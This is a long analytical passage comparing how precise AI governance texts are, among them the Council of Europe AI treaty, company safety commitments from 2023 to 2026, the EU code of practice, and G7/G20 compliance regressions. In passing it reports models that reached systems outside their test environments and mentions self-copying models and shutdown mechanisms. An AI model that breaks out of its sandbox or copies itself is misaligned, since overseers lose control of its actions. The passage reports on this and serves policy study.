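Most of the main duties in the Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) begin with "Each Party shall", where a party is a state or the EU once it has formally joined. The UN resolutions contain nothing as firm about what states must do.

Each party to the treaty must ensure that AI is used in line with human rights, and must protect democratic institutions, privacy and equality. It must also have a system for identifying and reducing AI's risks. Some of the duties are fairly concrete. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the party must ensure that relevant information about the system is documented, and that people affected by a decision get enough of that information to contest it. For example, someone who loses a welfare payment because of an algorithm should be able to find out why and complain to an authority.

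Other duties are weaker than they sound. Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply by considering a ban and deciding against it.

The treaty also leaves parties much discretion over how to comply. Its most common formula, used 14 times, is that a party shall "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is not an authoritative interpretation, "maintain" is there so that existing laws can be enough. The measures can be non-binding, such as guidance or circulars, and the treaty isn't intended to create any new human rights obligations. A government with good laws could therefore join and comply fully without changing anything, much as Russia did under Kyoto.

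Parties have the most discretion over private companies. The treaty's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the same rules and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice in writing. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, includes three of these declarations. Norway will apply the rules to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they are. Parties can change their declarations at any time.

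The treaty's exemptions are broad too. It doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what an AI company does with a new model before release may therefore fall outside the treaty.

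### How parties would be monitored

A Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' own representatives, oversees the treaty. Each party has to send the Conference a report within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter", in a format the Conference will choose. The treaty sets no schedule for the Conference's meetings and doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

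At the international level, this reaches level 2 on the scale of checking, since parties report on themselves in a common format. The Conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and can't penalize breaches.

Oversight may be stronger at the national level. Each party must have at least one independent body that oversees compliance and has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". A body that could demand documents or enter premises would reach level 4 or 5. But each government decides what powers are necessary, and the explanatory report lets parties place oversight functions within government bodies.

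The treaty is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October, the Dutch database listed the same 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the EU in May. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs those three and one more.

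The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. Even if four more countries ratified before the end of December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first reports might not be due until spring 2029.

### Whether legal force makes a text more specific

The treaty has many numbers, but like those in the UN resolutions, they concern procedure. The Conference has twelve months to adopt its rules of procedure, the first report is due within two years, and a party that wants to leave must wait at least three months. Articles 4 to 22, which set out the duties about AI, contain no quantities and no deadlines for governments to act. They also contain nine hedges such as "as appropriate". For example, parties need to require testing before first use only "where appropriate".

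Governments stayed vague about conduct even when they were writing law, so the Assembly's lack of legal power can't fully explain why its resolutions are vague. The treaty does include some things that the declarations lack, such as duties to report and to set up an oversight body. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, it is high on obligation, fairly low on precision and low on delegation.

The AI treaty's most precise passage may be its definition of an AI system. The drafters took that definition from the OECD, whose AI recommendation is non-binding. This fits what Schwab and colleagues found about definitions in national texts.

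There are two good replies to the criticism that the treaty is vague. First, it is a framework convention, and its preamble says that parties may supplement it with further instruments on specific issues, so it could lead to detailed rules as the Vienna Convention on ozone did. Second, vagueness does less harm where a court can fill in the details. Summit declarations have no such court, and the treaty has none of its own, but all members of the Council of Europe are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets many of the rights the treaty refers to.

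The comparison also gives some support to Raustiala's idea that governments accept more demanding terms when a text isn't binding. The non-binding Paris Call covers more of what happens inside AI companies than the treaty does. Developers promised to build shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use, stages that the treaty largely leaves out. But this is only one pair of texts, and they have different purposes and signatories. The 2025 Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration are also non-binding, and they demand far less than the treaty.

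The EU's approach suggests that precise rules are more likely to come from legislatures than from treaties. The EU will meet its treaty obligations regarding companies through a law it had already passed, and the treaty will add an international duty to keep some such rules in place.

### Autonomous weapons and the call for a global framework

All three Assembly resolutions exclude military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, mainly under a separate UN treaty on conventional weapons. Natorski notes that scholars have often described how hard it is to reach agreement there.

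On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments didn't decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

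The decision is another procedural commitment with a deadline. By late 2028 anyone will be able to check whether the experts have produced a text, but no government has yet agreed to restrict any weapon. Leaving the text's legal status open may also make it harder to draft, because a government that might accept a strict limit in a political declaration has reason to resist the same words if they could end up in a treaty.

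Two days later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). None of the six summit declarations combines a deadline with a demand for checking, as his speech did. But he can't commit any state, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

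Governments will have an opportunity to act in 2027, when the second Dialogue takes place in New York and the session in which the Assembly will review the Compact opens in September. Their plans for those meetings are much more modest than what Guterres wants. They have agreed to consult on "common understandings" but not to create any independent oversight.

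## What companies have promised

Companies are better placed than governments to make precise promises about building and testing AI, because they can do the work themselves rather than having to get somebody else to do it.

Besides the Paris Call, five voluntary texts from July 2023 to September 2026 set out what developers should do. The table shows the most concrete action in each. A threshold here is a level of risk or capability at which a company has to do something, such as add safeguards or stop.

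| Text | Most concrete action | Deadline | Threshold | Reporting | Main hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models, partly with independent experts | Before release | None | Publish each system's capabilities and limits | Open-ended verbs such as "prioritizing" |
| Hiroshima code, Oct 2023 | Publish transparency reports on significant releases | None | None | The same reports and, since 2025, an optional OECD questionnaire | "as appropriate" |
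| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework | The French summit of February 2025 | Each company sets its own | Public, with exceptions | Approaches "may evolve" |
| New Delhi commitments, Feb 2026 | Publish statistics on how people use AI | The next summit | None | The statistics themselves | Free choice of languages and tests |
| White House accord, Sept 2026 | Work with an outside auditor | None | None | To a committee of the company's board | "robust", "as intended" |

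### The White House list of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The original fact sheet is still available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

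The firmest promise is to test AI systems for security problems before releasing them, with independent experts doing part of the testing. A company that released a model without any outside testing would clearly break it. But the fact sheet sets no minimum amount of outside testing, so a few hours of work by one consultant might be enough. O'Brien and Miller, two reporters who covered the announcement, noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

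The companies also promised to report publicly on their systems' abilities and limits, and on how people should use them. Anyone can check whether a company has published such a report.

Most of the other promises use verbs with no defined endpoint. The companies commit to "investing in" security, "facilitating" the discovery of vulnerabilities and "prioritizing" research on risks to society. Any spending on security, however small, counts as investing in it. The eighth promise, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, is hard to tell apart from the companies' ordinary business.

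None of the eight promises includes the qualifier "where appropriate". Adding it would hardly weaken them, because a promise with no stated amount already commits a company to little.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed in October 2023 and is much more detailed, with 11 actions and an explanation of each. For instance, a transparency report should describe the safety evaluations that a developer ran, the model's main limitations, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The code also names dangers that developers should look for, including help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Data that marks content as AI-generated should identify the model or service that made the content.

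The code's extra detail comes with more qualifiers. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear a total of 14 times, compared with five in the Bletchley Declaration. In one sentence, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", which combines a strong verb, a weak action and a hedge. Elsewhere the usual wording is "should" or "are encouraged to", because governments wrote the code for companies that had not yet agreed to it.

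In *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, Rapson (2024) considers transparency reports and the labelling of AI content the most concrete parts of the G7 code. She points out that the code suggests security controls without specifying them. It also tells organisations not to build systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but leaves them to decide which risks are substantial.

The G7 governments' only promise in the code was to develop proposals for monitoring tools, with no deadline. They asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft framework between July and September 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application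 of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that had agreed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The framework is a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions. Its seven areas are risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human interests, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Organisations describe their practices in their own words. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name and invites them to update their answers every year. The first round closed in April 2025 and produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A simpler version, meant to help smaller firms take part, came out in June 2026.

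This is level 2 on the scale of checking, so a reader can compare two companies' answers to the same question. But the questionnaire has no pass mark, and the OECD says that listing a participant isn't an endorsement or certification. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sat on the task force that informed the design, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. They know the subject well, but they also had a reason to avoid awkward questions.

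The companies' answers can still be more useful than the code, because the code is vague and any detail comes from the companies. If a company writes that it brings in outside testers before every major release, it has made a public claim that a journalist can investigate.

### Taking the Seoul commitments apart

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 took this division of labour much further. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists three outcomes that companies should achieve and has eight numbered paragraphs on how to achieve them.

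In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company made one dated, observable promise, which was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. This is the most specific promise in the five company texts. It has all five parts of specificity, and anyone can look for the document.

In the framework, a company also has to set thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. A note at the end adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". No other company text comes as close to explicitly calling for checkability.

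The fourth paragraph contains the most consequential promise, which is more ambitious than anything in any government declaration. In the extreme, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. A company that kept this promise might have to abandon a product it had spent heavily to build.

But the company makes every decision this promise depends on. It chooses the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate". It assesses whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether safeguards bring the risk back down. The text requires companies to *consider* the results of outside evaluations, but again only "as appropriate".

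Suppose two companies worry about the same danger. Company A's framework rules out releasing any model that lets untrained people complete more than half the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure. Company B's rules out releasing any model that would "significantly increase" the risk of a biological attack. Each company then builds a model that helps untrained testers complete 60 percent of the steps.

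Company A has to add safeguards or withhold the model. Company B can decide that the increase isn't significant and release its model the next day. Both have kept the Seoul promise, but it restrained only Company A, which wrote the more precise threshold. Next year Company A could raise its threshold to 70 percent.

The text allows the companies' approaches to change. Because the science is changing, they "may evolve", provided the companies explain the changes in public updates. This applies to the approaches in all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to build a model that is too dangerous. Only the three outcomes are fixed, and they are very general. Under the first, for example, companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". The requirement to explain changes is at least easy to check, since anyone can compare two versions of a framework and see whether the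 company gave reasons for the differences.

Two more clauses limit what outsiders can learn. Companies promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this as a significant limit. Companies should still share the withheld details with governments or other trusted bodies, "as appropriate". In the last numbered paragraph, they promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks, which a company could do by saying that no outsider takes part.

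The signatories also reaffirmed versions of the eight White House promises. Some of the wording is softer than in the 2023 fact sheet. "Sharing information" became "work toward information sharing", and the promise about labels now covers only audio and visual content. But the fact sheet was the government's summary of a longer document, so it may have made the 2023 promises sound firmer than they were.

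### Promises that a company can rewrite

The Seoul text contains no thresholds. They are in the companies' own frameworks, which can be far more detailed than anything 16 competitors would sign together. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from 12 companies. It shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all updated theirs.

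Some updates change a company's central promises. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, the company dropped the pause commitments that applied regardless of what its competitors did. The Next Web reported this in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) because the statement's organisers had cited the change as a reason for criticism.

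It isn't clear whether a change like this is consistent with the Seoul text. A critic can cite the promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high, while the company can cite the clause that lets its approach evolve. No court or monitor is responsible for deciding who is right. Anthropic's reputation suffered somewhat, which might not have happened if its original promise had been too vague for anyone to notice the change.

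OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, so the strength of OpenAI's promise now depends partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI said that before relaxing any safeguards, it would check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would publicly acknowledge the change.

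There is a good case for letting companies write their own thresholds. In May 2024 nobody could reliably measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so any number agreed in Seoul might soon have looked wrong. Companies that can revise their frameworks can also tighten them as tests improve. Requiring every company to accept the same limit would probably have led to a very weak limit or far fewer signatories.

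A company has the strongest reasons to loosen a threshold just when the threshold starts to matter. A limit doesn't affect the company's business while no model is near it, but once a finished model crosses it, the company must either lose the revenue or rewrite the document. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, told Computer Weekly that it was "vital" to get international agreement on red lines for AI development. Governments still haven't agreed on any, so the companies' own thresholds are the only ones available.

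### New Delhi: two narrower promises

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made two promises, neither of which concerned severe risks. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms, according to Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

The first promise was to publish statistics about how people use AI, drawn from anonymised data, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), companies will publish by the next AI summit, either directly or by contributing to international efforts. The promise is specific in most respects, and a missing publication would be easy to spot unless the company said its figures were included in an international report.

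The promise isn't very ambitious, at least for some signatories. Anthropic had been publishing statistics of this kind in its Economic Index since February 2025. The promise also has no minimum amount of data, so a single chart of the industries that use a chatbot most would probably count.

In the other promise, companies commit to testing how well their AI systems work across languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. They can choose the languages, tests and systems, so a firm could start with languages its systems already handle well and leave the rest for later. The promise has no deadline, and companies don't have to publish their results.

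*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two opposite reactions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, said that dangers from child safety to loss of control were discussed with great urgency in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome". Both can be right, because the first promise is well drafted by the standards of these texts but has little to do with preventing harm.

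### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 returned to the subject of safety. It is two pages long, including the signatures, and its title is uncertain. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

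Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
- An internal team to make sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

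This is more specific about who inside a company is responsible than any earlier company text. An outsider could ask each firm to name its auditor and the members of its board committee, and a firm with no answer would clearly have broken its promise.

The auditor applies a much weaker standard. According to Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company itself decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs a filter to block half of all dangerous requests, and the filter blocks half, the auditor can report that the control works. The accord requires "robust" controls but doesn't say how robust, so it again leaves the detail to documents that each company writes for itself.

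One clause promises a result, namely that companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects it to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models that had reached systems outside their test environments. A single break-in would show that a company had broken this promise, but an outsider could hardly show that a company had kept it, because a lack of reported break-ins may only mean that nobody noticed or disclosed one.

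The accord sets no deadlines or thresholds and does not require companies to publish anything. The auditor may get level 4 access, but the findings go to the board, so readers outside the company would have to take its word that an audit took place and went well.

Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could have done the checking, but it isn't one of the four layers. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, which makes the accord less ambitious than it looks. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

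### What a regulator adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers many of the same topics. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce severe risks whether or not they sign. The code gives them one accepted way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

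Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must write a safety framework, as under the Seoul commitments. They still define their own levels of acceptable risk, so there is no shared threshold. But they have to justify those levels and give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They can change the framework later, but they must record what they changed and why, and the AI Office will read the new version.

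The code is also more precise about conduct than any of the voluntary texts. A developer that learns its model may have helped cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure must report this to the authorities within two days. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The Paris Call's clause on reporting incidents has no time limits.

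The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's global turnover.

The EU code shows that a text can be tied to binding law and still be quite precise, unlike the Council of Europe treaty, which is binding but vague. One plausible reason is that the EU already had an office to apply the code, and its staff need to know which day a report is due. The EU also didn't need every company to agree, as the host of a voluntary pledge does, because the law would apply to them anyway.

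### Whether later promises are more specific

The five voluntary texts didn't become steadily more specific. The answer differs from one component to the next.

Company commitments have become clearer about who does what. The 2023 fact sheet assigns everything to "the companies", while the 2026 accord distinguishes the people who run the controls, the internal team that checks them, the outside auditor and the board committee.

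The Seoul text is the most specific about what companies should do and what their promises apply to. It sets out what companies should put in a framework and defines the "frontier AI" that the text covers. The first New Delhi promise is about as concrete but covers something much less important. The accord is more specific about organisation than about what counts as a dangerous model.

There has been no progress on quantities. None of the texts gives a minimum number of tests, a level of spending or a shared limit on risk. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds later, in another document.

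The Seoul and New Delhi commitments each set a deadline, and the accord sets none. Both deadlines are for publishing something, as deadlines in government texts usually are. Both are tied to "the next summit" rather than a date, so they move if the host reschedules the meeting.

Companies' promises about reporting have become weaker. In 2023 they promised to report publicly on their systems' abilities and limits. In 2024 they promised to be open about their safety measures, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. Under the 2026 accord, companies report to their own boards. The OECD questionnaire partly makes up for this, but only for companies that choose to answer it.

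The role of outside checks has grown unevenly since 2023. The White House commitments called for independent experts to do part of the testing, and the Seoul signatories promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved. The accord requires an independent auditor without the qualifier "where appropriate", which is firmer than what developers agreed to in the Paris Call six weeks later. Neither text specifies who picks or pays the auditor.

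## Statistics from G7 and G20 summits: do deadlines and targets help?

The largest body of evidence on wording and compliance comes from G7 and G20 promises on subjects from taxation to wildfires. Researchers in Toronto, with partners in Moscow for the G20, have scored compliance with hundreds of these promises and used the scores in regressions. A regression estimates how much higher or lower compliance is when a promise has a feature such as a deadline, holding the other measured features constant. Most of the people who ran the regressions belong to the groups that produced the scores, so little of this evidence is independent of Toronto's method.

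In the largest study, Rapson and Kirton's *AI for Global Governance*, G20 members kept commitments with dates, multi-year timeframes or sums of money less often, and commitments with firm verbs more often. The study used 5,994 assessments of G7 members and 7,940 of G20 members, each a verdict on whether one member kept one commitment. The "AI" in the title is a tool for predicting compliance.

### Odds and chances

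The study's charts present these effects as changes in probability, but that can hardly be right. In the G7, the effect for social policy commitments is +166 percent. G7 members fully met 62 percent of all their commitments, and raising a 62 percent chance by 166 percent would give a probability of 165 percent.

The figures are almost certainly changes in odds, which this type of regression normally produces. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. G20 members fully met 54 percent of their commitments, so the odds were 0.54 / 0.46, or about 1.17. Mentioning a date is associated with odds 40 percent lower, or 0.70, which corresponds to a chance of 0.70 / 1.70, or 41 percent.

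The last column of the table makes the same conversion for the other features.

| Feature of a G20 commitment | Reported effect | Chance of full compliance, starting from 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | +55% | 65% |
| Firmer verb | +37% | 62% |
| Multi-year timeframe | −37% | 43% |
| Date | −40% | 41% |
| Sum of money | −55% | 35% |

A date is therefore associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points, whereas a 40 percent cut in probability would have been a drop of 22 points. If a phrase such as "by 2030" counts as both a date and a multi-year timeframe, the two effects combine and the probability falls to about 31 percent.

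An earlier version of the study, Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, gave similar results. Compliance was about 15 points lower for commitments with a date and 12 points higher for those with firm verbs. This is weak confirmation, because the summits in the earlier version, from 2008 to 2018, are also in the later study.

The number of assessments makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The earlier study's 5,407 assessments cover only 277 commitments, and the later study's 7,940 probably cover about 400, since the G20 had 20 members. All 20 governments share a commitment's deadline and anything else unusual about it, such as a war that makes it harder to keep. The later study's sample for judging the effect of deadlines is therefore closer to 400 than to 8,000.

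Wording and circumstances together also explain very little of the variation in compliance. Models that include every feature account for 7.3 percent of it in the G7 and 8.3 percent in the G20, as measured by McFadden's pseudo R², which tends to be lower than the ordinary R². On data held back for testing, a regression predicted compliance correctly 67 percent of the time. Always guessing "fully met" would be right about 62 percent of the time for the G7 and 54 percent for the G20.

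Rapson and Kirton got much better predictions, 88 percent for the G7 and 86 percent for the G20, from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. But a random forest can predict well from the country and the subject alone, so these results don't show whether deadlines help. The test may also have been too easy. If the model was trained on the verdicts for Canada and Germany and tested on the verdict for Japan on the same commitment, the training data already contained much of the answer.

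They used their prediction tool to list the 20 commitments from the G20's 2023 New Delhi summit that members were most likely to miss. Only three include a year. None of the 11 in the riskiest group does, and eight of those 11 are about trade, including an undated promise to "support policies that enable trade and investment". A commitment's subject seems to affect the tool's predictions more than whether it has a date.

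### Results that conflict

The study's G7 results don't show the same pattern. Their chart includes effects for ministerial meetings, references to democracy or human rights, official bodies and hosting the summit, but none for dates, money or verbs.

Results from other regressions also differ between the two forums. *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts* (Bracht and Nguyen 2018) found that compliance was lower for commitments with multi-year deadlines, and that one-year deadlines and numerical targets had no statistically significant effect. *Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts* (Bracht and Nguyen 2018) found that compliance was slightly higher for commitments with multi-year deadlines, though the effect was weak in one version of the model and not significant in another. Targets again had no significant effect.

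Some older studies found that short deadlines help. *Explaining Compliance with Regional and Global Summit Commitments* (Kirton and Bracht, 2015) summarises two studies of G8 health commitments in which one-year deadlines raised compliance, and in the second, multi-year deadlines lowered it. Both covered 1996 to 2005, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. The paper also cites a study of finance and development commitments in which a timetable was one of the two features that raised compliance most.

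The table compares the results on deadlines and targets.

| Study | Commitments | One-year deadline | Multi-year deadline | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapson and Kirton, G20 | About 400 | Lower for any date | Lower | Not shown |
| Kirton and Rapson, G20 | 277 | Lower for any date | Lower for any date | Not tested |
| Bracht and Nguyen, G20 | 59 | Not significant | Lower | Not significant |
| Bracht and Nguyen, G7 | 243 | Not shown | Slightly higher | Not significant |
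| Health studies in Kirton and Bracht, G8 | 30 and 35 | Higher | Lower in the second study | Not shown |

Average compliance was also slightly higher for G7 commitments with deadlines. In *G7 France*, a book of briefings for the 2026 summit, Kokotsis reports 88 percent compliance with energy commitments that had deadlines, compared with 85 percent for all energy commitments. The book's climate chapter gives 76 percent for commitments with deadlines and 74 percent overall. Kulik, in the same book, reports that gender commitments with at least one catalyst averaged 76 percent and those with none 73 percent, and that the commitments with the lowest compliance lacked specificity. These comparisons do not adjust for other differences between the commitments.

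Deadlines are associated with lower compliance in the G20 and with similar or slightly higher compliance in the G7. Commitments with multi-year deadlines generally have lower compliance than those with short deadlines, though not in the G7 regression. Numerical targets have no clear effect in either forum.

### Too few commitments

Bracht and Nguyen started with 151 G20 commitments but could use only 59 observations in their regression. Their estimate for one-year deadlines is close to zero, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about nine. The estimate is not significant, which here means that one-year deadlines could either help or hurt.

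Another of their results shows how unstable such a small regression can be. They estimated that a multi-year deadline lowers a commitment's score on its own but raises it a great deal when the commitment also names an agent to carry it out. Adding up the coefficients gives a commitment with both features a predicted score of about 1.65, on a scale that stops at 1, so the result is weak support for advising drafters to combine the two.

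Testing many features on many subjects can also produce results that look significant by luck. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) lists features that go with higher compliance in each of 12 subjects. Short deadlines are on the list for climate, specificity for health, and both deadlines and specificity for the reform of international financial institutions. But the result on financial institutions is based on only 11 assessed commitments. If researchers tested 22 features in each of 12 subjects, they would run 264 tests, and about 13 would look significant by luck alone at the usual 5 percent threshold.

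New evidence about deadlines accumulates slowly. Only one of the 20 commitments that van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored from the G7's 2025 summit sets a deadline. At one a year, it would take 50 years to collect 50 commitments with deadlines. The 2025 commitment, to "align with commitments" to halt and reverse deforestation by 2030, scored 75 percent in the final report, against an average of 80 percent.

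### Monitoring

There is even less evidence on monitoring. *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) gives average compliance scores, on a scale from −1 to +1, for G20 commitments with various features. Commitments in which members promised to monitor themselves scored highest, at +0.64 (82 percent). Those with timelines averaged +0.37 (about 69 percent), and those with numerical targets averaged +0.21 (about 61 percent).

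The self-monitoring average covers only four commitments. A fifth with a score of zero would have lowered it from 82 to 76 percent. The figure for targets is based on two of the 42 commitments that had a target, and the figure for timelines on 17 of the 197 that had a timeline. Scoring different commitments could easily have changed the ranking.

However, Kirton and Bracht report lower compliance with G8 health commitments after two changes in monitoring. Compliance averaged 82 percent before Toronto began publishing interim scores in 2002 and 74 percent afterwards. It averaged 78 percent before the G8 set up a working group in 2009 to monitor its development promises and 65 percent afterwards. Neither comparison shows that monitoring lowered compliance. The financial crisis came just before the working group, for example, and the commitments themselves changed from year to year.

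These results concern whether promising or adding some form of monitoring improves behaviour. They provide little evidence about the higher levels of checking, because neither a self-monitoring promise nor a Toronto report gives anyone access to information a government wants to keep private.

### Harder tasks attract dates

Kirton and Rapson think commitments with deadlines have lower compliance because a date makes them harder to keep. They don't advise leaders to drop deadlines, and say leaders may reasonably want them anyway. This fits the theory that a precise promise can change more behaviour despite a lower compliance score.

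Promises with dates may also be harder to keep for reasons other than the date. The New Delhi list includes a commitment to "halve the digital gender gap by 2030" and another to "continue to integrate the perspectives of the developing countries" into the G20's agendas. The first would be harder to keep than the second even without its date.

Research from outside the Toronto group supports the view that precise promises tend to be more demanding. Tørstad and Wiborg, in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, analysed all the national pledges under the Paris Agreement on climate change and found that the ambiguous ones were less ambitious. They argue that a government unsure of what it can deliver promises less because it fears the consequences of failing. If G20 commitments follow the same pattern, those with dates have lower compliance partly because they are harder to meet.

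Subject matter may also explain some of the lower compliance with dated promises, though probably not all of it. The earlier G20 regression didn't control for subject, and average compliance was 80 percent in macroeconomic policy but 67 percent in development. Long-dated goals are common in development, so dates could have looked harmful partly because compliance there was lower. The later study did include subjects and still found lower compliance with dated promises. Within a subject, however, the dated promises may still be harder to keep.

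Differences between members could explain why the penalty appears only in the G20. In the earlier study, compliance ranged from 85 percent for the European Union and the United Kingdom to 56 percent for Saudi Arabia. If the managerial school is right, poorer governments should struggle most with demanding promises, whatever their intentions, and the G20 has more such governments than the G7. Estimating the effect of dates separately for richer and poorer members would help test this explanation.

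A score that covers about one year is also a poor measure of commitments with long deadlines. In 2007, leaders of the Caribbean Community made promises on diseases such as diabetes and cancer. According to Kirton and Bracht, countries had carried out about 10 percent of the agreed measures by 2008, 33 percent by 2010 and 45 percent by 2013, so a one-year assessment would have missed most of what they did.

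### Stricter scoring of precise promises

The scoring rules also favour vague promises. When a commitment has a target several years away, scorers using the Global Governance Program's coding manual must work out how much a member should have done so far. For a non-financial goal, a member that is on schedule gets +1, one that is behind but takes new action gets 0, and one that is behind and takes no new action gets −1. Scorers also give more weight to the more specific parts of a commitment, especially numbers and dates.

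Suppose a government raises its aid budget by 10 percent in a year. If leaders had promised to "increase support for developing countries", the government would probably get +1 (100 percent). If they had promised to double aid in six years, the manual would require a rise of about 12.5 percent a year, so the same increase would probably get 0 (50 percent) unless the government had made larger increases earlier.

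Suppose ten governments make each promise, and four of them fall slightly behind schedule on the precise one. The vague promise scores 100 percent and the precise one 80 percent, although each government did the same thing in both cases. That 20-point gap is larger than the 13 or 15 points associated with dates in the G20 regressions. Scoring alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the real one, though the example doesn't show how much of the real gap comes from scoring.

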